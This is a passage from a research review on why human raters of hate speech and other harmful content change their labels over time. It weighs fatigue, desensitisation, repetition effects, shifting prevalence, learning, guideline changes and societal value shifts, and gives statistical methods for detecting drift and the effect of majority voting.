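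The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts support the reply better. Someone who placed the slider at random would do so on the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs as often as on the other prompts, yet only 5% of raters scored those two questions more than 30 points apart. Random placement could therefore explain about a fifth of the large gaps on the app and reactor prompts. This is a rough estimate from one pair of questions, and it misses careless skimming. A rater who skims can still see that a question about somebody's degree is harmless, but might miss the phrase that makes another prompt dangerous.

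The kidney study also suggests that inattention explains little of the inconsistency. On the easy choices, people picked their less usual patient at most 1% of the time. If careless people choose at random, half of their careless answers will match their usual choice, so at most about 2% of answers were careless. That would account for only about one percentage point of the 12% to 14% of unusual choices on the controversial questions. Accidental clicks were probably rare too, because people had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

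On each of the three controversial questions, people also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6 for their usual answers. Hasty reading should have made the departures faster. Distraction can slow people down, but Boerstler and colleagues had already removed the longest response times and every session in which someone failed an attention check. The delay therefore fits hesitation over a close decision better than it fits inattention.

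## Fatigue and repeated exposure to harmful material

Carelessness was rare in the kidney study, but participants made at most 60 choices per session. Professional moderators may read hateful comments all day for months, and they can get tired or get used to the material, or both.

### Tiredness and practice

A tired rater may read only the first few words of a comment, look for slurs instead of following the argument, or choose whichever answer takes the least effort. The effect depends on how she labels the comments she skims. Suppose 40% of comments are harmful and she skims 10% of all comments. If she guesses evenly on those, she will call about 41% of all comments harmful, so her rate hardly changes and her mistakes look like random flips. If she marks them all acceptable, her rate drifts down to 36%. On a project that penalises missed hate speech, she might mark them all harmful, and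 her rate would drift up.

An ordinary retest can miss drift that occurs within each session. Suppose an annotator labels 200 comments in each round, 80 of them harmful, and in the second half of each session she marks one comment in ten acceptable without reading it. If the order changes between rounds, she will miss about four harmful comments each time, mostly different ones. About 4% of her labels will flip, equally in both directions, and McNemar's test will find no drift, although she becomes more lenient during every session. To detect this, the project has to compare her labels on early and late comments within a session.

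Raters can speed up because they are tired or because they have had practice, so speed alone doesn't show fatigue. A night's sleep should relieve tiredness without undoing the effects of practice. If a rater is still fast the next morning and still correctly labels items with known answers, she has probably become better at the job. Workload and speed both changed during the long job in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, which makes it hard to separate fatigue from practice.

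### Long labelling jobs

The largest study of quality over time found almost no decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, for three to nine months. In the task closest to labelling, workers checked whether a question and its answer fitted an image. Among the 177 people who did at least 100 rounds of 50 checks, agreement with the majority answer was 88.1% when they started and 89.0% when they finished. The average time per check fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, as we would expect if workers gained practice without becoming fatigued.

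These workers could stop whenever they were tired, unlike salaried moderators. Most of the 3,913 people who tried the task never reached 100 rounds, and those who found it exhausting may have left. The analysis also tracks each person from their first task to their last, so averaging would hide an hour of tired work at the end of every evening.

Agreement with the majority also can't reveal drift that all the workers share, because if they had all become more lenient together, they would still have agreed with each other. Hata and colleagues did send 15,000 image descriptions and answers to new workers six months later, and 99.3% of the majority verdicts stayed the same. But those were mostly factual questions about what a picture shows, and shared drift is a bigger danger when workers judge whether a comment is hateful.

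About 7% of workers asked to describe parts of an image did eventually fall back on phrases so general that they would fit almost any picture. The phrases were still correct, so accuracy didn't fall. If 95% of the comments a rater sees are harmless, she could similarly mark everything acceptable and be right 95% of the time.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Twitter posts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell sharply, from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 posts to 0.60 in the seventh, on a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per post to under nine. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held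 steady, and they spent about as long on posts they disagreed on as on the rest.

Two of the students also gave the same label to more posts in a row as the job went on, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. Their average runs grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. However, runs also get longer when one or two labels become more common. With the finished dataset's mix of labels, posts in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 even if everyone paid full attention, and a rater who used only two labels, equally often, would average 2. A change in the posts, or in how the students used "neutral", could therefore account for much of the increase.

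The best predictor of agreement on a post was how close in time the students labelled it. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this. If each student's standards drifted independently, two students should disagree as often when they label at the same time as when they label a week apart. The near-perfect agreement within a minute suggests a shared influence, perhaps talking in the same room, although they couldn't see each other's labels on the screen. The students also spread the later batches over more days, some of them close to exams, so the effects of time apart, workload and fatigue are hard to separate. None of them relabelled any posts, so the study can't show whose standards changed.

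*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) included hidden repeats. Two annotators labelled sentences from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. One kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. Between them, they changed five labels to "annoying" and four away from it. One annotator used "annoying" for 5.6% of recent sentences in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, where tiredness should have changed it, so the annotator more likely applied a different standard on the second day. The second batch also came after the researchers had analysed the first, which may have influenced the annotator.

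Fatigue probably explains little of the one-in-four flip rate among crowd workers judging hate speech. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. The crowd workers labelled only 96 comments per round.

### The order of comments and questions

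Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgements of hate speech depended on where in the sequence an item appeared. Fatigue is a possible cause, but a rater who reaches the fortieth comment is also more practised and has 39 other comments to compare it with.

The order of the questions also affects labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to different versions of a task in which they labelled Twitter posts for hate speech and offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of posts as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Raters may have felt less need to call a post hateful after they could call it offensive. Fatigue could also have contributed in the versions where people answered one question for all their posts before starting the other. A project that swapped the questions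 between rounds could mistake this seven-point difference for drift.

### Softening the wording

Hateful comments may be tiring because of their content as well as their number. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether milder wording would help. In the study, 80 people acted as moderators for a fictional Korean news site and decided whether to keep or delete 100 comments, half of them hate speech. Some people read the original comments. Others read versions that hid the target group or replaced offensive expressions with milder ones. The remaining group read comments with both changes but could click to see the original words.

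| What people read | Severity of hate speech (1 to 5) | Fatigue before and after | Minutes taken | Hate speech deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original comments | 3.94 | 2.60, 9.05 | 18.1 | 62% |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 2.25, 6.20 | 18.1 | 54% |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 2.80, 8.35 | 26.1 | 67% |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 3.75, 10.50 | 25.2 | 71% |

People who read altered comments rated them as less severe but were no less tired afterwards. Fatigue rose by about four to seven points in every group, on a scale from −28 to 54, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Mood also worsened in every group. Park and colleagues suggest that milder wording may have reduced distress but required extra effort, since people often tried to work out what the original had said. People who read softened comments took about eight minutes longer.

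Nobody in the experiment read only harmless comments, so the results can't separate fatigue from hate speech from fatigue due to making 100 decisions in a row. The experiment also compared groups of people rather than early decisions with late ones, so it doesn't show whether the tired moderators changed their standards.

Lower severity ratings didn't lead to fewer deletions. Two of the three groups that saw altered comments deleted more hate speech than people who saw the originals, though with 20 people per group, a difference of less than about 17 points would be hard to tell from chance. If a comment seems milder but the rater's threshold for deleting it also falls, the label can stay the same. Most research on repeated exposure measures how offensive people find something, not whether they would remove it, so it may not show whether their labels change.

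### Getting used to hate speech

Desensitisation is a weaker emotional response to something unpleasant after repeated exposure. In a laboratory study, *The sensory channel of presentation alters subjective ratings and autonomic responses*, people found disgusting sights, sounds and textures less disgusting when they encountered them again, but smells stayed as disgusting as before. If hateful comments work the same way, a rater who has read hundreds of them should find each new one slightly less severe. Comments just above her threshold would then fall below it, and she would become more lenient.

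The best-known evidence comes from *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018), which reports two surveys and a small experiment in Poland. According to The Journalist's Resource (2017), a website that summarises research, 39 white Polish students in the experiment read hateful comments in an online forum, while 36 others read harmless ones. Both groups then answered questions about accepting members of minorities as neighbours, co-workers or relatives, and rated how offensive the hateful comments were. The students who had read hate speech beforehand found the comments less offensive and were more prejudiced.

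If the students rated the same comments that one group had just read, as this description says, the experiment can't show whether that group became less sensitive to hate speech in general or only became familiar with those comments. Either effect could change how a moderator labels repeated comments, but only a general loss of sensitivity would also affect new ones.

In the surveys of 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers, people who often encountered hate speech considered it less offensive. Exposure may have reduced their sensitivity, but people who don't mind hate speech also have less reason to avoid the places where it appears. Among the adults, frequent exposure was associated with *less* prejudice once the researchers controlled for differences in sensitivity, and they couldn't explain this result.

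*When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, Langenkamp's thesis at the University of Oslo, tested whether familiarity makes offensive statements seem less offensive. Americans on Mechanical Turk read half of a set of offensive statements, then rated the full set. Contrary to the main prediction, they didn't find the repeated statements less offensive than the new ones. But they rated statements that appeared later as less offensive than earlier ones. This fits a general loss of sensitivity better than an effect of seeing the same words twice. It could also reflect tiredness, or people adjusting their use of the scale as they learned how bad the statements could get.

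*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, which showed eight invented social media posts to each of 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. People rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first, but were more willing to delete them. Whether people appear to become more lenient or stricter can therefore depend on whether a project collects severity scores or decisions to delete.

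Desensitisation doesn't easily explain both results. People rating the first post had nothing to compare it with. After seeing a few posts, they may have kept the top of the scale for the worst, since some of the later ones said that members of a group should be killed. The task may also have made them more conscious of hate speech as a problem. In the same study, people who had just judged the posts were eight percentage points less likely than others to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions publicly. Seeing eight posts in a survey is very different from moderating for months, but the result shows that exposure doesn't always make people more permissive.

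Evidence about exposure in everyday life is also mixed. The review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* cites studies in which bystanders who often saw hateful content became less sensitive to it and intervened less. Yet in survey research at the University of Vienna, described by Barr, people who saw more hateful or uncivil content were more likely to answer back. They became less sensitive mainly to incivility, the mildest kind. Munzert and colleagues found that having seen or received hate speech online made no clear difference to how people judged posts. If the Vienna result applied to raters, they might label fewer insults as harmful over time but label threats as before.

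Desensitisation may also be reversible. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, a brain-imaging study of how people respond to others' pain, cites evidence that encouraging empathy can make people sensitive to hate speech again. A moderator who had become lenient could then become stricter after a holiday or a training session, and the direction of drift in a retest would depend on when it took place.

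### Wrongdoing that becomes familiar

The psychologist Daniel Effron found that people judge a misdeed less harshly if they have read the same description before. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022) reports his seven experiments with about 3,300 people, on misdeeds ranging from everyday wrongdoing to business scandals. The main reason seems to be that a description provokes less anger the second time, and people judge how wrong something is partly by how angry it makes them. The effect was weaker when Effron told people to rely on reason instead of feeling.

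The effect of repetition also appears outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct as they went about their lives. After 15 days, people rated the misconduct in those headlines as less unethical than misconduct they hadn't read about. More repetitions generally made them more lenient.

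A retest is a repeated exposure. When a rater sees the comment about the flats again after two weeks, it may anger her less because she has read it before, and she may mark it acceptable even though her standards for new comments haven't changed. Repetition also makes statements seem truer, as the text-message experiment confirmed. If the claim that newcomers "get the flats" sounds more plausible the second time, she may be more likely to read the comment as a complaint about housing.

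This effect is probably small in a typical retest. People saw many of the headlines several times, whereas a rater has usually seen each comment once. However, *True and Moral by Repetition*, a study of stereotypes, cites research in which each further repetition adds less to how true a statement seems. If moral judgements behave similarly, the first repetition, which is the one a retest involves, has the largest effect.

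There is no clear sign of the moral repetition effect so far in retests of harm labels. Langenkamp found no difference between old and new statements, and those statements were closer to hate speech than headlines about companies are. The annotator who relabelled French comments for Delaval and colleagues changed labels slightly more often towards toxic, which is the opposite of the moral repetition effect, but there were too few comments to rule out chance.

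### When clear cases become rare

A rater may also judge each comment against the others she has seen recently. After an hour of slurs and threats, the comment about the flats seems mild, but it may seem severe if a filter has already removed everything worse.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed that people's categories can expand in this way. They had people judge whether each dot in a long series, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. For some people, half of the dots came from the blue part of the range throughout, while for others that share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. When blue dots became more common, the category of blue shrank.

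The same thing happened with threatening faces and with proposals for scientific studies, a task closer to content moderation. People acting as an ethics committee decided whether each proposed study should go ahead. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A rater who behaved the same way would become stricter as harmful comments became rarer, without noticing that her standards had changed.

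A later paper, *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), reproduced the expanding category when people got no feedback. When people learned after each decision whether they had been right, the effect reversed, and they became less willing to put ambiguous items in the rare category. This matches a long-standing finding that people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. A crowd worker who never gets feedback might therefore become stricter as hate speech becomes rarer, while a moderator whose decisions an auditor regularly corrects might become more lenient. However, the feedback experiments used simple images with correct answers, and an auditor's judgment of a borderline comment is much less certain.

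The mix of comments can also change between rounds of a retest, for example when a project adds harmful comments to the second round. If a rater first labelled the comments in a stream that was 4% harmful and then relabels them in a set that is half harmful, the dot experiments predict that she will become more lenient. The design of the retest could then cause flips, even if she would have repeated all her labels in the original stream.

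### When the predictions conflict

The table shows what each effect predicts, assuming that any change in how severe a comment seems also changes its label.

| Effect | Predicted drift | Comments affected | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | Towards the rater's default answer | Those late in a session | Real labelling jobs, mostly on subjects other than harm |
| Desensitisation | More lenient | Old and new | A small experiment and surveys |
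| Moral repetition | More lenient | Only those she has seen before | Experiments, including one in daily life |
| Changing prevalence, without feedback | Stricter when clear cases become rarer, more lenient when they become more common | Mainly borderline ones | Laboratory judgements |

Suppose a platform improves its automatic filter, so that raters who used to see 40 clearly hateful comments in every 100 now see only five. Any desensitisation should keep raters fairly lenient, at least for a while, but seeing fewer hateful comments should make them stricter. If the two effects were about equally strong, they would cancel out. Raters would remove borderline comments at the same rate as before, and the project would detect no drift. If hateful comments became more common instead, both effects would make raters more lenient, and the labels alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

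Nobody seems to have measured these exposure effects in people who label harmful content for a living and then relabel the same comments. The order effects in hate speech labelling come from real but short annotation tasks, and the long-term studies of labelling quality concern images and sentiment. The simulation by Park and colleagues came closest to moderation work, but they didn't measure desensitisation.

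A retest could separate some of these causes by mixing old comments with new ones of similar severity. If a rater becomes more lenient only on the old ones, repetition is the likely reason. If she becomes equally lenient on both, her threshold has risen or she has become less sensitive to harmful material in general. These comparisons work only if both rounds have the same share of clearly harmful comments and equally long sessions.

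## Learning and shifting thresholds

A rater who changes her labels in one direction may be getting better at the job. In her first week, she might pass the comment about the flats because she doesn't realise that "they" means immigrants. By week three, after reading dozens of similar comments, she recognises the complaint and marks it hateful. A retest would record a flip, and would show drift towards strictness if she had learned to spot many such comments. But if the project's rule forbids attacks on immigrants, her later labels are better.

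If a project has a written rule, labels improve when they follow the rule more closely. If the project asks for personal opinions, a rater can still improve by understanding the comments better, but a change of opinion is not an improvement or a mistake.

### Practice and new instructions

*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) reports that annotators needed less and less of the surrounding conversation to label the forum's posts. The paper attributes this to learning, but the annotators may also have started to rely on familiar cues. That would be a problem because, as the paper notes, not every expression with a racist cue is hate speech.

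The same project discussed the annotators' inconsistencies after a first round and then rewrote its guidelines. Clearer wording can improve agreement between raters a lot. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes changes to scoring rules, such as specifying "two supporting details", that raised it by up to 30%. But new guidelines can also change what counts as hateful. If the first version covers only insults and threats, and the second adds claims that immigrants take public housing, a rater can correctly label the comment about the flats acceptable under the first and hateful under the second.

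Exam boards use calibration to hold raters to the same standard while the rules stay fixed. Raters score a set of answers to show that they understand the rules and can apply them across the whole scale. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes calibration as a way to control drift. But a successful session can also cause flips, because a rater who had misread the rules will label some items differently afterwards.

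### Relabelling after a long job

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether a long labelling job changes the people who do it. They had 25 raters look for manipulation in texts about teenagers, mostly dialogues, which a language model had written and people had edited. For each text, raters ticked any of 20 techniques they saw, such as flattery or guilt. Ten raters were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15 were teachers, parents and teenagers, whom the study counts as non-experts.

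Each rater labelled 30 texts in the first week, 174 or 175 others over the next two weeks, and the first 30 again in the fourth week. A rater working at a steady pace would relabel each text after about three weeks. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Experts | Non-experts | All raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-agreement | 0.514 | 0.394 | 0.442 |
| Agreement between raters, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 | 0.319 |
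| Agreement between raters, second round | 0.405 | 0.286 | 0.327 |
| Techniques per text, first round | 2.06 | 2.68 | 2.43 |
| Techniques per text, second round | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.42 |

On average across the techniques, raters kept 65% of their first-round labels, yet the total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. If the 65% holds for the labels as a whole, raters dropped about 640 labels and added about 630.

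The steady total also hides opposite shifts in the two groups. Experts found 11% more techniques per text in the second round and non-experts found 6% fewer, so the difference between the groups shrank from 0.62 techniques per text to 0.22. The paper doesn't report whether either shift is larger than chance would produce. If both shifts are real, experts became more willing to call something manipulation and non-experts became less willing.

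Raters were most consistent about techniques with an obvious behavioural sign. They kept about 75% of their labels for flattery and for "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable. For "liking", a vaguer technique, they kept only 40.8%. They most often replaced "liking" with "labeling", a change they made 15 times. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that raters were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more precise ones. But the three most common substitutions account for only 36 of the roughly 640 dropped labels, so this refinement explains few of the changes unless many rarer substitutions follow the same pattern.

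### Whether the raters became more competent

The raters felt more competent. Their average certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and they rated their own skill and confidence higher too. They also worked faster, with the average time per text falling from 6.56 minutes to 5.86. Having read the 30 texts before probably helped, but raters had already been speeding up on new texts during the main job.

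However, raters found the work harder. Their scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, with increases in mental demand, effort and frustration, and they thought they had performed worse. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a stage of learning at which people notice more of their own mistakes. Fatigue, which would also raise effort and frustration, seems a less likely explanation because experts listed more possible consequences of the manipulation in the second round (3.27 per text, up from 2.28), and tired people would probably write less.

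None of this shows that the second set of labels was more accurate, because the study had no independent correct answers. Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for indirect signs of quality instead. One was agreement between raters, which rose overall, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested which round of labels was more useful to a language model. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 30 labelled examples from one round and had it label the texts from the main job. Its score was the average overlap between the techniques it chose and those that most raters had chosen, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30 examples, it scored 0.521 using first-round labels and 0.536 using second-round labels. With three examples, the difference was 0.001. A smaller model, trained on about 140 texts, scored 0.268 with first-round labels and 0.275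 with second-round labels. When the researchers counted a technique as present if two of the five raters had chosen it, instead of three, the differences between rounds were no longer significant.

Even the larger gain may not reflect better labels. After the first round, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. They discussed none of the texts, but their answers could have changed how raters used the categories. The second-round labels and the main-job labels, which served as the correct answers in the model test, both came after that session. If the session led raters to use the "labeling" category more broadly, second-round examples would help a model match the main-job labels whether or not the broader usage was right.

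A larger study could separate these explanations. Some raters could relabel the 30 texts after three weeks without doing the main job, which would show how much people change without practice. Others could skip the calibration session. Raters have to change some labels to correct their mistakes, so independent experts could also settle the correct answers for some of the texts in advance, to let the researchers check whether the flips were mostly corrections.

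### Severity ratings nobody has tested for drift

The same project collected ratings that are closer to a judgement of harm. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the public dataset, which contains 749 pairs of first-round and second-round answers. Raters scored how serious the consequences of giving in to the manipulation might be, from 1 (minimal or none) to 5 (serious). They couldn't see their earlier answers when they scored the texts again.

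The paper on annotators' competence doesn't report how these severity scores changed, but anyone could use the files to check for drift. The simplest test is to calculate each rater's average signed change. If a rater's scores typically move by about one point at random, an average shift of roughly 0.4 points over 30 texts would be distinguishable from chance. A shift shared by all 25 raters would be detectable even at just under 0.1 points.

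The test has to compare raters with themselves, because different raters used the scale very differently. In one text, a mother tells her son that nobody will take him seriously if he wears ripped jeans. A rater from the teenage group called the possible consequences significant, while a communication expert called them moderate. Across the dataset, agreement on severity was not much better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.143.

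Raters were also supposed to skip the severity question if they saw no manipulation in a text. A rater who saw none in week one and some in week four would have only one severity score, and an analysis that dropped such pairs would lose some of the clearest changes. Raters separately scored from 1 to 5 whether manipulation was present. They almost always answered this question, so it offers a useful check. Neither scale measures whether the text is hateful or unsafe, so any drift would be only indirect evidence about content moderation.

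### Weekly feedback from an expert

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), unlike the manipulation study, had independent answers to check the labels against. Two outside teams labelled 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Two people labelled each meme separately and then settled on a final set of labels with a third person. Every week, an expert in argumentation relabelled about 100 of the finished memes and met the team to discuss its mistakes.

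The expert found 1,102 cases where a team had missed a technique and 706 where it had marked one that wasn't there. In another 193, the team had picked out the right words but named the wrong technique. Overall, the teams marked fewer techniques than the expert did, as they would if their threshold for labelling one was too high.

The larger team made significantly more errors in week 1, before it received feedback, than in the rest of the campaign. False detections of particular techniques surged in weeks 3 and 7 and fell quickly after the expert's feedback, but missed techniques remained common throughout. Bassi and colleagues suggest that false detections come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, while missed techniques may come from mental overload or lapses in attention. If the same is true of hate speech, feedback could soon stop raters from flagging every swear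 word, but might do less to help them notice polite attacks like the comment about the flats.

The study had no comparison team working without feedback, and the memes were different each week. An unusually bad week is also likely to be followed by a better one, even without the expert's feedback. The improvement since week one is better evidence that feedback helped than the recoveries from individual peaks in the error rate, though ordinary practice could also have produced it. The labellers never labelled the same meme twice, so the study shows changes in their error rate but not how often they would have changed their own labels.

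In this study, agreement between labellers had no reliable week-to-week relationship with how well their labels matched the expert's, so it was a poor guide to improvement. Discussion seemed to help, since kappa with the expert was between 0.13 and 0.38 for individuals and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the final labels. But the expert was reviewing those final labels, which may have influenced the expert's own answers.

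### How exam boards track severity

Essay examiners also drift in how they score. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American high-school students take for university credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale.

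Testing researchers often separate raters from essays with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each essay and the severity of each rater together. For binary harm labels, an equivalent model would be:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = severity of the comment − rater's threshold

As before, *p* is the probability that the rater calls the comment harmful. If her threshold rises by 1, her odds of calling a given comment harmful fall to about 37% of what they were.

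The standard model assumes that a rater's severity never changes. Some later versions estimate it separately for each period, but an estimate is unreliable if she scored little in that period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) instead assumes that her severity in one period depends on her severity in the period before. If she scored only a few essays on Tuesday, her scores from Monday and Wednesday can then help estimate her severity that day. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a score may also depend on the essays a rater has just read, which models of this kind often ignore.

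No model can detect drift if everything a rater sees is new. If she calls fewer comments harmful in June than in March, either her threshold has risen or the comments have become milder. Exam boards solve this by repeating some items, which are called anchors. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studies a method in which current raters rescore papers from an earlier round of the exam. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT* (2007) uses benchmark essays to look for changes in individual readers.

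Suppose a project mixes the same 100 anchor comments into a rater's work in March and in June. She calls 50 of them harmful in March and 40 in June, with 14 flips from harmful to acceptable and four the other way. Among the new comments she labels, 40% are harmful in March and 30% in June. To estimate how many of June's comments she would have called harmful by her March standard, the project can compare odds:

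1. On the anchors, her odds of saying harmful fell from 50:50 to 40:60, or from 1 to 0.67. Her March odds were therefore 1.5 times her June odds.
2. On the new comments in June, her odds were 30:70, or 0.43.
3. Multiplying 0.43 by 1.5 gives 0.64, which is a rate of 39%.

So nearly all of the ten-point fall came from a change in her threshold, and the comments had hardly changed. This shortcut works best when the anchors are about as severe as the new comments, because the labels on easy anchors barely change when the threshold shifts.

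The correction is also imprecise. With 18 flips among 100 anchors, the true fall on such comments could plausibly be from 2 to 18 points, which would put the corrected June rate between about 32% and 48%. With 400 anchors, the range would narrow to roughly 35% to 43%. Even a precise correction would give only the overall rate, not which comments she would have labelled differently. And if she had become more lenient because she had come to understand the guidelines, converting her labels back to the March standard would restore her old mistakes. The project would need anchors with trusted answers to find out whether that had happened.

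Comparing raters with each other can't reveal drift that they share. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of an AI system that interviews job applicants. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and because the stricter one joined partway through, the average scores hid an improvement in the system. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over five months. But their method assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both had slowly become more lenient, the system would have seemed to improve even if it had stayed the same. Rescoring some of the earliest recordings at the end would have tested for that.

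The total effect of drift can be tiny in a well-monitored programme. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the scoring company Measurement Inc.'s account of its own research, reports that raters became stricter on some parts of an English test and more lenient on others, which changed students' overall results by less than one point on scales spanning at least 432 points. Harm labels may be less stable because many projects have no anchors and a dataset may depend on a handful of raters.

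### When public values change

The standard itself may shift when a public event changes what people consider harmful. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest, as one example, the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment and assault, which spread worldwide in October 2017. A rater who labelled a joke about groping harmless in 2016 might have labelled it harmful in 2018. If the project has a fixed rule, though, the event shouldn't change the label unless the rule refers to current norms, for example by asking what a reasonable person would find degrading.

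Some evidence shows that people's attitudes did change. *Views of sexual assault following #MeToo* (2020) followed about 500 Americans through four surveys, two before the movement, one at its peak and one six months later. Both men and women became less dismissive of sexual assault, and the change lasted. This result is the most relevant to self-agreement because the researchers surveyed the same people before and after the movement began. However, they measured general attitudes and had no comparison group of people the movement hadn't reached.

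Larger surveys of different people fit the same pattern. *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence* (Abrams, 2025) compared 1,276 people in Scotland in 2014 with 857 in 2019. Average victim-blaming scores fell from 2.25 to 2.01 on a seven-point scale, and scores for holding perpetrators responsible rose from 3.06 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. The people surveyed in 2019 were also generally more liberal and less attached to traditional gender roles, so #MeToo may have been only part of the cause.

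A change in attitudes doesn't always make people stricter about individual cases. *#MeToo Effects on Juror Decision Making* describes a 2019 survey that reused the summary of a rape case from a 2010 study. People thought the defendant about as likely to be guilty as before (71% compared with 74%), but only 36.6% would have convicted him, down from 71.4%. That comparison exaggerates the fall because some 2019 participants read a new version with a male victim. Among those who read about a female victim, as in 2010, 46.2% would have convicted.

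The remaining drop seems to reflect a higher threshold, with people needing more certainty before convicting. This may even have been an improvement, because the case was based on a wrongful conviction and the summary left plenty of room for doubt. However, the 2019 survey had only 158 participants, and they weren't the people surveyed in 2010, so differences between the samples could explain some or all of the change.

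The evidence is weaker still for harm labels. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) combines toxicity labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023 for comments from the same source. Different annotators produced each set, and the 2023 group were experts, so the labels can't show whether anyone's values changed. No published study seems to have asked the same raters to label the same harmful comments before and after an event like #MeToo.

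Changing values probably explain few of the flips in retests only two weeks apart, unless a major event happens in between. A project that already repeats anchor comments could check whether labels shift after such an event. After #MeToo, for example, we would expect many raters to have become stricter about sexual comments at around the same time and stayed stricter, while their labels for other comments changed no more than usual.

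## What unstable labels do to a dataset and how to reduce the damage

Collecting more labels helps with random flips, which add noise to a dataset, but it can worsen drift, which changes what the labels mean.

Suppose a rater gives her usual answer 85% of the time on every comment. Even a classifier that always predicted her usual answer would match only about 85% of the labels from a single round, which limits the accuracy a developer can measure. Random departures from her usual answer, or flips, also make classifiers look more alike. If one classifier predicts her usual answer for 90% of comments and another for 80%, they will match 78% and 71% of her labels if her flips are unrelated to their mistakes, so the difference shrinks from ten points to seven. In practice, flips and mistakes both tend to fall on borderline comments, which would shrink it further. The better classifier still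 scores higher on average, and a large enough test set would show this.

A larger test set doesn't correct for drift. If raters mark 10% of a chatbot's responses unsafe in March and 8% of a new version's responses unsafe in June, the new version may be safer, or the raters may have become more lenient. Drift can also bias training data. If raters become more lenient between labelling comments about an election in March and comments about immigration in June, a classifier trained on both could miss more hostility towards immigrants than towards politicians.

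### What majority voting can fix

Many projects have several people label each comment and keep the majority label. Suppose three raters share the same usual answer and each gives it 85% of the time, independently of the others. The majority label will be the usual answer with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 93.9%. If the raters label the comment twice, the majority label flips when it is the usual answer in only one of the two rounds, which has probability 2 × 0.939 × 0.061, or 11.4%.

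| Raters per comment | Majority gives the usual answer | Final label flips between rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 5.2% |

The model predicts that with 22 raters, the final label would flip on fewer than one comment in 4,000. But in their 2023 retest of hate speech labels, Abercrombie and colleagues found that individual raters flipped on 25.5% of comments and the majority label of the 22 raters flipped on 11.6% (88.4% agreement, kappa 0.77). The model predicts about that rate for three raters.

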